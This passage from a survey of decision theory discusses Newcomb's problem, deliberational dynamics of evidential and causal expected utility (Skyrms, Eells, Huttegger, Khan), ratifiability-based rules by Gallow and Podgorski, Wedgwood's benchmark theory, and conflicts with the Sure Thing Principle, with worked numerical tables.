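Jeffrey reached a similar conclusion without mentioning a common cause. He held that an agent acts on the credences and desires it has at the end of deliberation. Once it knows these, it knows nearly as much about the prediction as it will after acting.

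Lewis granted that a fully rational agent can't face a Newcomb problem if full rationality includes self-knowledge. But he thought decision theory should also guide partly rational agents, who may be unable to tell how strong their desires are, or may act on something other than their beliefs and desires. Huttegger, who is concerned with ideal agents, answers that causal decision theory is demanding too, since its agents have to weigh all the relevant causal hypotheses. But V and U still rank the options differently for Lewis's partly rational agent.

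### Skyrms's counter-argument

Eells and Jeffrey said little about how an agent comes to know its final beliefs and desires. Skyrms modelled the process and found that an evidential deliberator can get stuck before it reaches two-boxing. According to Huttegger, his argument rests on two assumptions:

1. The agent follows Skyrms's law of motion, so its credences shift towards the act with the higher V.
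2. The gap between P(M | one box) and P(M | two boxes) varies continuously with the agent's credence in two-boxing, and shrinks to zero as that credence approaches 0 or 1.

The second assumption expresses the idea that an agent knows its own final attitudes better as it becomes surer of what it will do.

An urn that Jeffrey describes in *Decision* has this property. The agent's choice and the prediction are independent draws from one urn of tickets marked "1" and "2", in an unknown proportion. At first the agent thinks every proportion equally likely. Drawing a "1" is then evidence that the urn contains many "1" tickets, so the agent's credence that the predictor foresaw one-boxing is 2/3 conditional on one-boxing and 1/3 conditional on two-boxing, a gap of 1/3. As the agent becomes more confident about which tickets are more common, its own draw becomes weaker evidence about the prediction.

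Let x be the agent's credence that it will take two boxes. With the densities Jeffrey uses, the gap is x/(1 + x) when x is at most one half, and (1 − x)/(2 − x) when x is larger. The gap equals 0.001 at x = 1/999 and at x = 998/999. Applying Skyrms's first assumption to the urn gives the following line of act credences, from certainty of taking one box at the top to certainty of taking two at the bottom.

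| Credence in two-boxing | Act with the higher V | What deliberation does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two boxes | Moves away after any small disturbance |
| Between 0 and 0.001 | Two boxes | Raises the credence |
| About 0.001 | Neither | Returns here from either side |
| Between 0.001 and 0.999 | One box | Lowers the credence |
| About 0.999 | Neither | Moves away after any small disturbance |
| Between 0.999 and 1 | Two boxes | Raises the credence |
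| 1 | Two boxes | Returns here from just below |

At nearly every credence, the act is strong enough evidence about the million to give one-boxing the higher V, so the agent becomes more confident that it will one-box. This growing confidence weakens the correlation. When the agent is about 99.9% sure of one-boxing, the evidence for the million just balances the extra $1,000. If it became any surer, two-boxing would have the higher V and its confidence in one-boxing would fall back. At the other balance point, a slight increase in its credence in two-boxing weakens the correlation and gives two-boxing the higher V, so that credence keeps rising until the agent is certain it will two-box.

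An agent that begins evenly split therefore ends up almost sure that it will take one box, though, in Skyrms's words, "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". Both acts have the same V at that point, so evidential decision theory arguably permits either. Causal decision theory forbids one-boxing, so the two theories still disagree.

Jeffrey drew a more hopeful conclusion from the urn, because V is higher for taking two boxes once the agent is sure enough of the urn's contents, even if most of the tickets are marked "1". But in his example, the agent's opinion of the urn simply moves towards one extreme with time. If deliberation follows V instead, an agent leaning towards one box stops at the balance point and never becomes that sure.

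### An urgency to decide

Eells replied by giving up the first assumption and keeping the second. In his model, which he called continual conditional expected utility maximization, the agent also has an attitude toward how urgently it needs to act. Late in deliberation, an agent in a hurry avoids indecision, and Eells argued that it ends up taking both boxes.

Huttegger objects that this changes the theory it was meant to defend. Evidential decision theory ranks acts by the agent's credences and utilities. Whether an agent rushes or procrastinates isn't part of that ranking, so Eells has in effect added a preference about deliberation to the rule for revising act credences. Khan agrees that this departs too far from evidential decision theory.

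Eells could include the urgency in the utilities by subtracting something from every outcome for each minute of delay, but this leaves the difference in V unchanged if the agent loses the same amount whichever act it chooses. Huttegger also doubts that urgency by itself would favour two boxes, and the urn example supports him. An agent at the stable balance point is 99.9% confident that it will one-box, so if it merely wanted to stop being undecided, one-boxing would be the obvious way to do it.

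### Huttegger's model

Huttegger keeps the first assumption and replaces the second. Skyrms's version lets the correlation disappear only when the agent is certain of an act, but deliberation might also end in indecision. An agent could know everything about its own attitudes and still be undecided, and its act would then add nothing to what it knew. So Huttegger treats the two conditional credences as variables with their own law of motion:

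- If P(M | one box) is higher than P(M | two boxes), the first falls and the second rises.
- If it is lower, the first rises and the second falls.
- Once they are equal, they stay equal.

Huttegger calls this the independence dynamics. The agent's state is now a point in a cube, with one axis for its credence in two-boxing and one for each conditional credence. The states in which the two conditional credences are equal form a diagonal plane, which he calls the Eells-Jeffrey manifold.

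Suppose the agent starts evenly split between one-boxing and two-boxing, with conditional credences of 0.9 and 0.1. The agent follows the Darwin rule with V in place of U. After every round, the agent moves the two conditional credences toward each other by equal amounts, halving the gap between them.

| Rounds completed | Gap | V(one box) | V(two boxes) | Credence in two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
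| 0 | 0.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.4 | $700,000 | $301,000 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.1 | $550,000 | $451,000 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0008 | $500,391 | $500,609 | 0.02 |
| About 1,920 | Practically 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0.50 |
| About 4,220 | Practically 0 | $500,000 | $501,000 | 0.99 |

For ten rounds the agent moves towards one-boxing, as in Skyrms's model. The gap then falls below 0.001, and the agent starts moving towards two-boxing. It does so slowly, like the causal deliberator who used the Darwin rule.

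The same reasoning covers every starting point in the interior of the cube, where none of the three credences is 0 or 1. If two-boxing is already the better act by V, the agent's credence in it rises, and the shrinking gap never reverses this. If one-boxing is better, the agent may lean towards it for a while, but the gap eventually becomes too small to outweigh the $1,000. From then on two-boxing remains the better act, and the agent's credence in it approaches 1.

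This also explains why the agent doesn't stop where Skyrms's deliberator stops. When the two acts have equal V, the agent's credences about its acts briefly stop changing, but its act is still evidence about the prediction. Huttegger sees no reason for a reflective agent to stop thinking while it could still learn something relevant about itself. Any further fall in the gap gives two-boxing the higher V.

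The agent in the table ends with credence one half that the million is there, which is odd for someone about to take both boxes and facing a 90% reliable predictor. Huttegger attributes the even odds to the simplifying assumption that the two conditional credences always add to 1. Without that assumption, the two credences can meet at any value between 0 and 1. He sketches one version in which an agent sure of taking both boxes also becomes sure that the opaque box is empty, but this requires a further assumption. The agent takes both boxes in every version.

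Huttegger shows that V leads to two-boxing if reflection makes the correlation fade whatever the agent is inclined to do. But the independence dynamics is an assumption about what reflection does, and the agent's calculations of V don't produce it.

### Problems without a dominant act

In Newcomb's problem, independence between act and prediction is enough for two-boxing because two-boxing is better whatever the prediction. Sobel's *Metatickles and Ratificationism* (1986) gives a case in which no act dominates. A man in a cinema wants popcorn but is nearly sure that the vendor has sold out. He also believes that a subliminal signal flashes on the screen if and only if there is popcorn, and that he will almost certainly go for popcorn if and only if the signal influences him.

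Suppose finding popcorn is worth 10 and a wasted trip −10. Staying is worth −2 if there is popcorn and 0 if there isn't. His credence that there is popcorn is 0.95 conditional on going and 0.01 conditional on staying, and his credence that he will go is 0.02. His unconditional credence that there is popcorn is then about 0.03.

V is 9 for going and −0.02 for staying, while U is initially about −9.4 for going and −0.06 for staying. An evidential deliberator becomes steadily more confident that he will go, and therefore that there is popcorn. If the correlation disappears only after he has become nearly certain of going, his credence in popcorn will be about 0.95 whichever act he considers, and going will still look better than staying. By then U is also higher for going. A causal deliberator who starts with the same credences instead becomes certain that he will stay.

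Sobel concludes that the metatickle defence fails even if the correlation always vanishes, because it may vanish after V has led the agent to the wrong act. An evidential decision theorist could answer that 95% of the people who go do find popcorn, but this defends V over U, and the metatickle defence was supposed to make choosing between them unnecessary. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argues again that ideal evidential and causal maximisers would act differently in some problems without a dominant act.

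Khan finds a related difficulty by applying Huttegger's model to Death in Damascus. She uses the variant in which the ride to Aleppo costs 1. Let s be the man's credence that the book names Aleppo conditional on his staying in Damascus, and f the same credence conditional on his going to Aleppo. Then:

V(stay) = 10s

V(go) = 9(1 − f) − f = 9 − 10f

The two are equal when s + f = 0.9. In the cube whose axes are s, f and his credence that he will go, the points that satisfy this equation form what Khan calls the plane of indifference. Staying has the higher V above this plane, where s + f is larger, and going has the higher V below it.

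The independence dynamics makes s and f approach each other but doesn't determine where they meet. Khan thinks the most plausible path is the shortest one, on which both change by the same amount and meet at their average. Adjusting only one would be arbitrary, since both express the man's opinion of Death's reliability. But on the shortest path s + f never changes, so the man never crosses the plane.

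| Starting value of s | Starting value of f | Sum | Common value at the end | V(stay) and V(go) at the end | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 5 and 4 | He stays |
| 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 4.5 and 4.5 | His act credences never change |
| 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.425 | 4.25 and 4.75 | He goes |

His initial conditional credences therefore determine whether he goes, and further reflection doesn't change this. In general, if surviving has utility a, dying has utility b and the journey reduces utility by c, the plane is s + f = (a − b − c)/(a − b). Increasing c lowers the plane, so fewer starting points lead him to go.

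In Newcomb's problem, the plane of indifference, where the gap is 0.001, is parallel to the Eells-Jeffrey manifold, and the whole manifold is on the side where two-boxing is better. Every path from the one-boxing side to independence therefore crosses the plane, whatever its route or speed. In Damascus, the plane cuts through the manifold at right angles, so each city is the better choice on part of the manifold. Khan concludes that the result depends on whether the plane intersects the manifold, and she expects this test to extend to other problems with two acts and two states.

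A causal deliberator with fixed conditional credences and a 90% reliable book ends up with credence 7/16 that he will go. (Khan gives 0.474 for a 99% reliable book, but with her payoffs the two cities tie at about 0.449.) An evidential deliberator could match this only by taking a path other than the shortest one, with his act credences and conditional credences changing at the right relative speeds. He would have to reach independence with s and f both at 0.45 and his credence in going at exactly 7/16. Nothing moves him toward that point, because every act credence is stationary when s and f are both 0.45. Khan reasonably calls such a reconciliation forced.

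Her comparison isn't quite even, though, because it lets the correlation fade for the evidential deliberator but not for the causal one. If both men's conditional credences followed the same shortest path, V and U would coincide at the end for each of them, and in the first row of the table both would stay. They would then agree because the causal deliberator, too, had stopped treating his choice as evidence about Death. He would stay in Damascus with credence one half that Death was coming there, although the book is right about 90% of the people who stay.

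### Whether the correlation should vanish

A predictor can be right about fully reflective agents even if their acts are no evidence of what she predicted, as with Stalnaker's predictor who always says "two". Suppose these agents all take both boxes, and she predicts this 90% of the time. An agent that knows it is fully reflective then has credence 0.1 that the million is there. If some accident made it take one box instead, that would be no reason to think she had predicted one-boxing, so the gap is zero.

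The predictor's reliability causes more trouble if some reflective agents end up taking one box and others two, and she can tell which will do which. Until an agent knows how its deliberation will end, its act is evidence about which group it belongs to, and so about the prediction. The correlation then fades only as the agent becomes confident of its act, as Skyrms assumes. Huttegger can still say that an agent who finishes deliberating undecided has nothing left to learn from its act, but only if the predictor foresaw no more than the agent's final state of mind. If she also foresaw which act the undecided agent would perform, as Death does in Schwarz's version of Damascus, the act remains evidence about the prediction.

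Huttegger accepts that reflection doesn't always remove the correlation. The correlation may remain if deliberation cycles, or if the agent thinks the predictor knows more than it does about how it chooses. He says that an agent acts with integrity if its choice depends only on its credences, its utilities and the decision rule it regards as correct. An agent whose act is still evidence about the prediction after full reflection doesn't believe that it acts with integrity. It thinks that hidden factors influence what it does, so it is partly in the position of an observer. Huttegger doesn't think this belief is obviously irrational, but he regards agents with integrity as the natural subject of decision theory.

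This makes Huttegger's claim weaker than Ramsey's, which he also discusses, that an agent's present choice is never evidence for that agent about the past. It also leaves out some of the cases that made Newcomb's problem interesting. In the usual description of the problem, the agent regards its act as strong evidence about the prediction at the time it chooses. An agent for whom the correlation has vanished no longer fits that description. V and U recommend the same act to that agent, but they still recommend different acts to an agent that does fit the description.

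Jeffrey eventually doubted that such an agent has a decision to make. In *Decision* he argues that Newcomb problems fix too many of the agent's credences. If the agent has fixed credences in each prediction given each act, and also in each act given each prediction, these determine its credence in each act. When all the reliabilities are 90%, for example, its credence in two-boxing has to be one half, and deliberation can't change it. But the problem only has to fix the credences in the predictions given the acts. The credences in the acts given the predictions can change as the agent makes up its mind, as they do in Skyrms's model. Joyce also rejects Jeffrey's conclusion. He thinks that agents in Newcomb problems can see themselves as choosing freely, and that the problems remain counterexamples to evidential decision theory.

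Huttegger points out that the correlation doesn't have to vanish completely, since two-boxing has the higher V once the gap is small enough. With the usual prizes, however, the gap must be below 0.001. If the predictor could guess the acts of agents in the same final state of mind with even 51% accuracy, the gap would still be 0.02, and V would be $19,000 higher for one-boxing.

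## Decision theories whose advice does not shift with act credences

Huttegger and Khan asked whether reflection could bring V into line with U. Other philosophers keep U's verdict on Newcomb's problem but change how an agent compares acts. They aim to make an act's permissibility independent of the agent's current act credences, so that deliberation isn't needed to fix the advice. Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, calls a theory stable if it can rank the acts given only the value of each act in each state and the agent's credences in the states conditional on each act. Evidential decision theory is stable because V uses nothing else.

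Armendt defends shifting advice as a response to new information. Gallow answers that a permission isn't genuine if it disappears as soon as the agent acts on it. Gallow also argues in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* (2020) that a man in Damascus knows before he chooses Aleppo what that choice would indicate about Death, so he can take this information into account from the start.

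### Comparing two acts

Recall that U(B | A) is the causal expected utility B would have if the agent learned that it was going to do A. On the supposition that it does A, the agent expects A to improve on B by

I(A, B) = U(A | A) − U(B | A)

An act A is ratifiable when I(A, B) is at least zero for every alternative B. David Barnett's *Graded Ratifiability* (2022) treats ratifiability as a matter of degree. Gallow and Abelard Podgorski use the same rule for two acts. The rule selects A over B if I(A, B) is greater than I(B, A).

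In Gallow's asymmetric Death in Damascus, surviving is worth 10, and Death correctly predicts the choices of 90% of people who go to Damascus but only 60% of those who go to Aleppo.

| Supposed act | U(Aleppo) | U(Damascus) | Improvement on the other city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 4 | 6 | −2 |
| Damascus | 9 | 1 | −8 |

Each choice looks like a mistake once made, but Aleppo is the smaller mistake, so the man should go to Aleppo. Under U, Damascus would become the better city once his credence in going to Aleppo passed 0.8. Mary should refrain from shooting for the same reason, since her regret would be 16.7 if she shot and 7.9 if she refrained. When the two cities are equally dangerous, any cost of travel makes staying compulsory.

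The rule also requires taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because two-boxing improves on one-boxing by $1,000 on either supposition. It disagrees with V in other cases too. Podgorski (2022), in *Tournament Decision Theory*, describes a predictor who puts $10,000 in box A if she foresees A. If she foresees B, she puts $1,000 in box B and pays $1,000,000 into the agent's bank account. V favours B because of the $1,000,000. The two-act rule favours A, because A improves on B by $10,000 if A is chosen, while B improves on A by only $1,000 if B is chosen.

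### The credence of one half inside the rule

Rearranging the inequality shows that A wins when

U(A | A) + U(A | B) > U(B | A) + U(B | B)

For an agent with credence one half in each act, U(A) is half of the left side and U(B) is half of the right side. So the rule always picks the act that ordinary causal decision theory would recommend to that agent.

This matters in the earlier case of the benevolent predictor, where taking box A when she had predicted B brought a fine of 10. An agent sure of A expected 8 and an agent sure of B expected 5.4, but to an agent with credence one half in each act, B looked better. The two-act rule therefore requires B. If the agent supposes B, B improves on A by 13.4, largely because A would bring the fine, while if the agent supposes A, A improves on B by only 7.4. It is odd to give up the bigger prize because of a fine that someone who confidently took A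 would probably never pay.

Podgorski can reply that the weights are equal because there are two standpoints from which to evaluate the acts, and neither has a better claim than the other. The weights don't express a belief. The rule can also use some of the evidence that seems relevant to the agent's choice. If the predictor has seen the agent's long record of taking B, this can raise the agent's credence that she predicted B, even on the supposition that it takes A. The rule ignores the record's further effect on the agent's credence about which box it will take.

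If all available acts were given equal weight, duplicating an act could change the advice. In Gallow's example, a fairy godmother has left cake in the city where she predicted the agent would go, with the same reliabilities as in his version of Death in Damascus. An agent with credence 1/2 in each city should go to Damascus. But if five equally good roads lead to Aleppo and the agent gives each of the six routes credence 1/6, its credence in Aleppo is 5/6, and U favours Aleppo. Gallow avoids this by always comparing acts in pairs, and proves that adding a duplicate of an act never changes his theory's preferences among the others.

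### Choosing what one knows to be best

Spencer (2023), in *Can It Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best?*, objects that graded ratifiability conflicts with the platitude that an agent may always choose the option it knows to be best. Gallow, in *It Can Be Irrational to Knowingly Choose the Best*, illustrates the conflict with Amelia, whose fairy godfather put $1 in envelope a if he foresaw her taking a, or $2 in envelope b if he foresaw her taking b. He is never wrong. If Amelia knows that she will take a, she can infer that a contains $1 and b nothing, yet the two-act rule requires b because its improvement is $2 and a's is only $1.

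Gallow accepts this result but argues that orthodox causal decision theory has the same problem. Suppose Casey faces a similar choice between $1 in envelope c and $100 in envelope d, and has credence 0.99 that he will take c. Gallow thinks that if Casey does take c and his evidence is good, he can know in advance that he will take it, and so know that c is better. But U(c) is 0.99 and U(d) is 1, so the theory requires him to take d. If his knowledge falls short of certainty, an unlikely outcome with high stakes can still affect what he should choose. People insure houses they know won't burn down for the same reason.

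This reply succeeds against anyone who thinks Casey can have such knowledge. Spencer denies that Casey can, arguing that nobody can know that one option is better than another while expecting the other to have the higher value. Gallow answers that one can know that Grant is taller than Emilia despite a tiny chance that a ray gun has made her enormous, even if that chance makes her expected height greater than his.

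### Three or more acts

With more acts, the agent can apply the two-act rule to each pair. In the Frustrater, the envelope holds $40 and the boxes $100 between them. If the Frustrater is 90% reliable and spreads his errors evenly, the values are:

| Supposed act | U(box A) | U(box B) | U(envelope) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box A | 7.50 | 92.50 | 40 |
| Box B | 92.50 | 7.50 | 40 |
| Envelope | 50 | 50 | 40 |

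1. Someone who takes box A expects to do 32.50 worse than with the envelope.
2. Someone who takes the envelope expects to do 10 worse than with box A.
3. The envelope therefore beats box A by 22.50, and beats box B by the same amount.
4. The boxes tie, since someone who takes either expects to do 85 worse than with the other.

So the envelope is the right choice. Gallow reaches the same verdict with slightly different amounts.

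The verdict depends on how much the envelope holds. If it held $20, taking a box would be 12.50 worse than taking the envelope, but taking the envelope would be 30 worse than taking a box. The agent should then take a box, although people who take boxes average only $7.50. The advice switches to the envelope above $28.75. Solomon's risk-averse agent has a similar threshold, at $25. These theories therefore don't support the argument from average winnings, even when they recommend the same option.

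Comparing acts in pairs can also produce circular preferences. In one of Gallow's examples, a predictor who is right 80% of the time puts $50 in box R if he predicts P, $150 in P if he predicts Q, and $100 in Q if he predicts R. When the agent compares the improvements, P beats Q by 115, Q beats R by 80, and R beats P by 15. On Barnett's view, as Gallow describes it, the agent should have these circular preferences. Gallow thinks that is irrational. He has the agent list its pairwise preferences from strongest to weakest and strike out any that would complete a circle with those already kept. Here the agent drops the preference for R over P and chooses P. The method comes from Nicolaus Tideman's voting rule, with the size of an improvement replacing the size of a majority. If the order of equally strong preferences affects the result, Gallow permits any act that comes out on top under at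 least one way of breaking the ties, subject to consistency conditions on how the agent breaks them.

Podgorski ignores the margins and looks only at which act wins each pair. He treats the decision as a tournament and considers several ways to choose the winners. He illustrates with the top cycle, which permits the acts in the smallest set whose members all beat every act outside it. Here it permits all three boxes.

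The two methods also differ on Hare and Hedden's crates, where B beats A by $1,000, C beats B by $1,000, and A beats C by $1,000,000. Given these margins, Gallow's method permits A or B and rules out C, while the top cycle permits all three. Podgorski finds permitting all three reasonable in a puzzling case, and it at least avoids saying that a rational agent must take C.

But both methods permit A, even though B is worth at least as much whatever the predictor foresaw. Gallow's method can even require an act that another act dominates. In a case by Spencer and Wells, the Frustrater puts $100 in whichever of two boxes he expects the agent not to point to. He always predicts correctly for people who point with their left hand, but only half the time for those who use their right hand, which costs $1. Whatever he predicted, pointing to a box with the left hand pays $1 more than pointing to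 the same box with the right. Yet pointing right-handed at either box beats pointing left-handed at the other by 98, whereas the left hand's advantage at the same box counts for only 2. The 98s come first on Gallow's list, so his method requires the agent to point with the right hand.

Spencer and Wells also think the right hand is the rational choice, and people who use it average $49 instead of nothing. Gallow responds that every act here is worse than some alternative by the two-act rule, so being worse than an alternative can't count decisively against any of them. This is a reasonable view of circular preferences, but it makes his theory harder to recommend to someone who takes two boxes because two-boxing dominates.

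### Wedgwood's benchmark and irrelevant options

Wedgwood, in *Gandalf’s Solution to the Newcomb Problem* (2013), also wants to stay close to causal decision theory while accommodating Egan's examples. He compares each act with a benchmark instead of with each rival in turn. If the benchmark is an average, his theory is equivalent to scoring an act by

U(A | A) − the average of U(B | A) over all available acts B

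With two acts, this theory ranks them the same way as the rule above. In the asymmetric Death in Damascus, Aleppo scores 4 − 5 = −1 and Damascus 1 − 5 = −4. In the Frustrater, the benchmark is 46.67 whichever act the agent supposes, so a box scores −39.17 and the envelope −6.67. Unlike the pairwise theories, this one still ranks the envelope first if it holds $20, because a box then scores −32.50 and the envelope −20.

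But a terrible option can change the benchmark. In Podgorski's example, Death reliably predicts which city a man will go to, and the man would rather die in Aleppo, among his friends, than in Damascus. Podgorski then adds a third city, Babylon, where the man would do at least as badly as in either of the others, whatever Death predicted.

| | Death predicted Aleppo | Death predicted Damascus | Death predicted Babylon |
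|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in Aleppo | 100 | 1,100 | 100 |
| Go to Damascus | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| Go to Babylon | 100 | −500 | −500 |

Without Babylon, Aleppo falls 450 short of its benchmark and Damascus 550, so the man should stay in Aleppo. Adding Babylon lowers the benchmark for Damascus more than the one for Aleppo. Aleppo now falls 300 short and Damascus only 200, so he should go to Damascus. In another of Podgorski's cases, the benchmark theory requires choosing the dominated city, because all three cities are equally bad when Death foresees that choice.

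Wedgwood replies by excluding options that don't deserve serious consideration, including dominated ones, before calculating the benchmark. Podgorski objects that evidential decision theory would also two-box if it could discard dominated acts in advance. He adds an objection from Rachael Briggs: if the bad option is made slightly better in one state, nothing dominates it and the exclusion no longer applies. This seems decisive against relying on dominance alone, since such a tiny gain shouldn't turn an option from one not worth considering into the only permissible one.

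Podgorski proves that any method of giving each act an overall score must agree with V if it entirely avoids such effects. Suppose that adding a third act never changes how two others compare. Let A and C have the same value as each other on the supposition of either, so that they tie. Then another act, B, must compare with A exactly as it compares with C. But B's values on the suppositions of A and of C, and the values of A and C on the supposition of B, can be anything, so none of them can affect the comparison. That leaves only the value of each act on its own supposition, which is V.

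His tournament does not use scores, but adding an option can still make another option permissible, as crate C does for crate A. Under the top cycle, adding an impermissible act never changes which other acts are permissible, and a dominated act is never compulsory. Adding Babylon therefore does not change which of the other acts are permissible.

### The conflict with the Sure Thing Principle

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed that an agent comparing two acts may ignore circumstances in which the acts are equally good. For example, if somebody offers you a bet that the world will end tonight, and no money will change hands if it does, you need only consider what happens if it doesn't. Gallow's causal version concerns a proposition E whose truth the agent's choice can't influence. If acts A and B are equally rational supposing E is false, then A is at least as rational as B overall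 exactly when A is at least as rational as B supposing E is true.

Gallow shows that no theory can combine this Sure Thing Principle with three other conditions:

- **Stability.** The theory ranks all the acts, without gaps or circles, using only the information described at the start of this section.
- **Risk neutrality.** For an agent indifferent to risk, the ranking depends only on the values U(B | A), however the states produce them.
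- **No uniformly worst acts.** An act is irrational if its best outcome is worse than the worst outcome of every alternative.

His argument relies on three games in which an agent takes box A or box B. The numbers here are chosen for convenience. In the plain game, an infallible predictor puts 1 in whichever box she expects the agent not to take. The glitch game adds a 10% chance, whatever the agent does, that the 1 goes into box A regardless of her prediction. The consolation game has no glitch, but if she foresees A, there is a 20% chance that she puts 0.5 in each box instead.

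| Game | U(A) and U(B), supposing A | U(A) and U(B), supposing B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0 and 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Glitch | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0 |
| Consolation | 0.1 and 0.9 | 1 and 0 |

1. The plain game treats the boxes symmetrically, so a stable theory must rank them equally.
2. Without a glitch, the glitch game is the plain game, where the boxes tie. With a glitch, A pays 1 and B nothing, so A is better. By the Sure Thing Principle, A is better overall.
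3. If there is a consolation, the boxes pay the same. If there is none, the consolation game is the plain game, where they tie. By the Sure Thing Principle, they tie overall.
4. The glitch and consolation games have the same values, so by risk neutrality a stable theory must rank the boxes alike in both. But A is better in one, and the boxes tie in the other.

Orthodox causal decision theory avoids this problem because its advice depends on the agent's act credences. In the consolation game, the boxes tie when the agent's credence in A is 5/9. Learning that there was no consolation would lower that credence to one half, which is where the boxes tie in the plain game. In the glitch game, learning that there was no glitch would not change the act credences. An agent in that game with credence one half in A values A at 0.55 and B at 0.45 before learning whether there was a glitch, as the Sure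 Thing Principle requires. A stable theory ignores act credences, so its advice does not take this difference between the games into account.

Gallow also rules out theories that keep only a weaker principle, which lets an agent ignore states where two acts have the same outcome, if they also let the agent discard a uniformly worst act without affecting the choice among the others. He begins with three acts, A, B and C, each yielding 1 in its own state, and arranges the conditional credences symmetrically so that all three must tie. A and B both yield nothing in C's state, so the weaker principle lets the agent ignore that state when comparing them. C yields nothing in the remaining states, so the agent can discard it. A is then worth 2/5 or 1/3 and B is worth 3/5 or 2/3, depending on which act the agent supposes it takes. The theory must still rank A and B equally, although B is better on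 either supposition.

### Which condition to give up

The ban on uniformly worst acts is hard to deny. Dropping the requirement that preferences be acyclic wouldn't help, since the three games involve only two acts. Someone could reject risk neutrality by arguing that, besides requiring a risk-neutral agent to value an even chance of $100 at $50, it treats a game in which the choice always matters the same as one in which it may not. But anyone who treats these games differently would have to explain why equal expected gains and losses should count differently for someone who doesn't mind risk.

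Gallow would keep stability and give up the Sure Thing Principle. The two-act rule violates the principle in the consolation game if the agent has to pay 0.05 to take A. A is then 0.85 worse than B if chosen, and B is 0.95 worse than A if chosen, so on this rule the agent should pay for A. Yet the agent knows that it would prefer B if it learned whether there was a consolation. If there was one, the boxes would pay the same and B is free. If there was none, A would be 1.05 worse if chosen and B only 0.95 worse. This should make a two-boxer uncomfortable if they reason that both boxes are better whichever way the prediction went.

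Jeffrey argued in *The Sure Thing Principle* (1982) that the principle is acceptable only with suitable qualifications. A natural qualification is that the agent's choice must give no evidence about E. The glitch meets this condition and the consolation does not, so the contradiction disappears. The two-act rule obeys the qualified principle in general, because when the choice gives no evidence about E, the rule's overall margin is an average of the margins with and without E, using the same weights for both acts. This looks like the best position for a defender of stability, though it abandons the principle in exactly the cases where causal and evidential decision theorists disagree.

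Violating the principle might also lead to losses over several choices. In *Costs of abandoning the Sure-Thing Principle*, Briggs (2015) argues that followers of Buchak's risk-weighted theory can end up with a plan that does worse than another in every state. Buchak replies that the argument fails but grants that her theory has drawbacks. Neither discusses stable theories, but the agent who pays 0.05 for A would have a similar reason to avoid free information about the consolation.

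Defenders of deliberation can't simply accept the Sure Thing Principle and reject stability. A theory that permits any act with positive credence at some equilibrium is stable, since the conditional credences determine the equilibria. Skyrms's and Joyce's theories are not stable, because the starting credences can affect their advice, but Gallow points out that they violate the principle too. In the glitch game, deliberation ends at credence 5/9 in A, where both boxes are permissible, although A is better if there is a glitch and no worse otherwise. The agent's credences have shifted just enough to cancel A's advantage, as they did when the ride to Aleppo had a cost.

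They can say that the Sure Thing Principle applies to comparisons of U at fixed credences, not to permissibility at equilibrium. Armendt doesn't need this distinction, because maximising U with current credences satisfies the principle. However, the advice then changes as those credences change.
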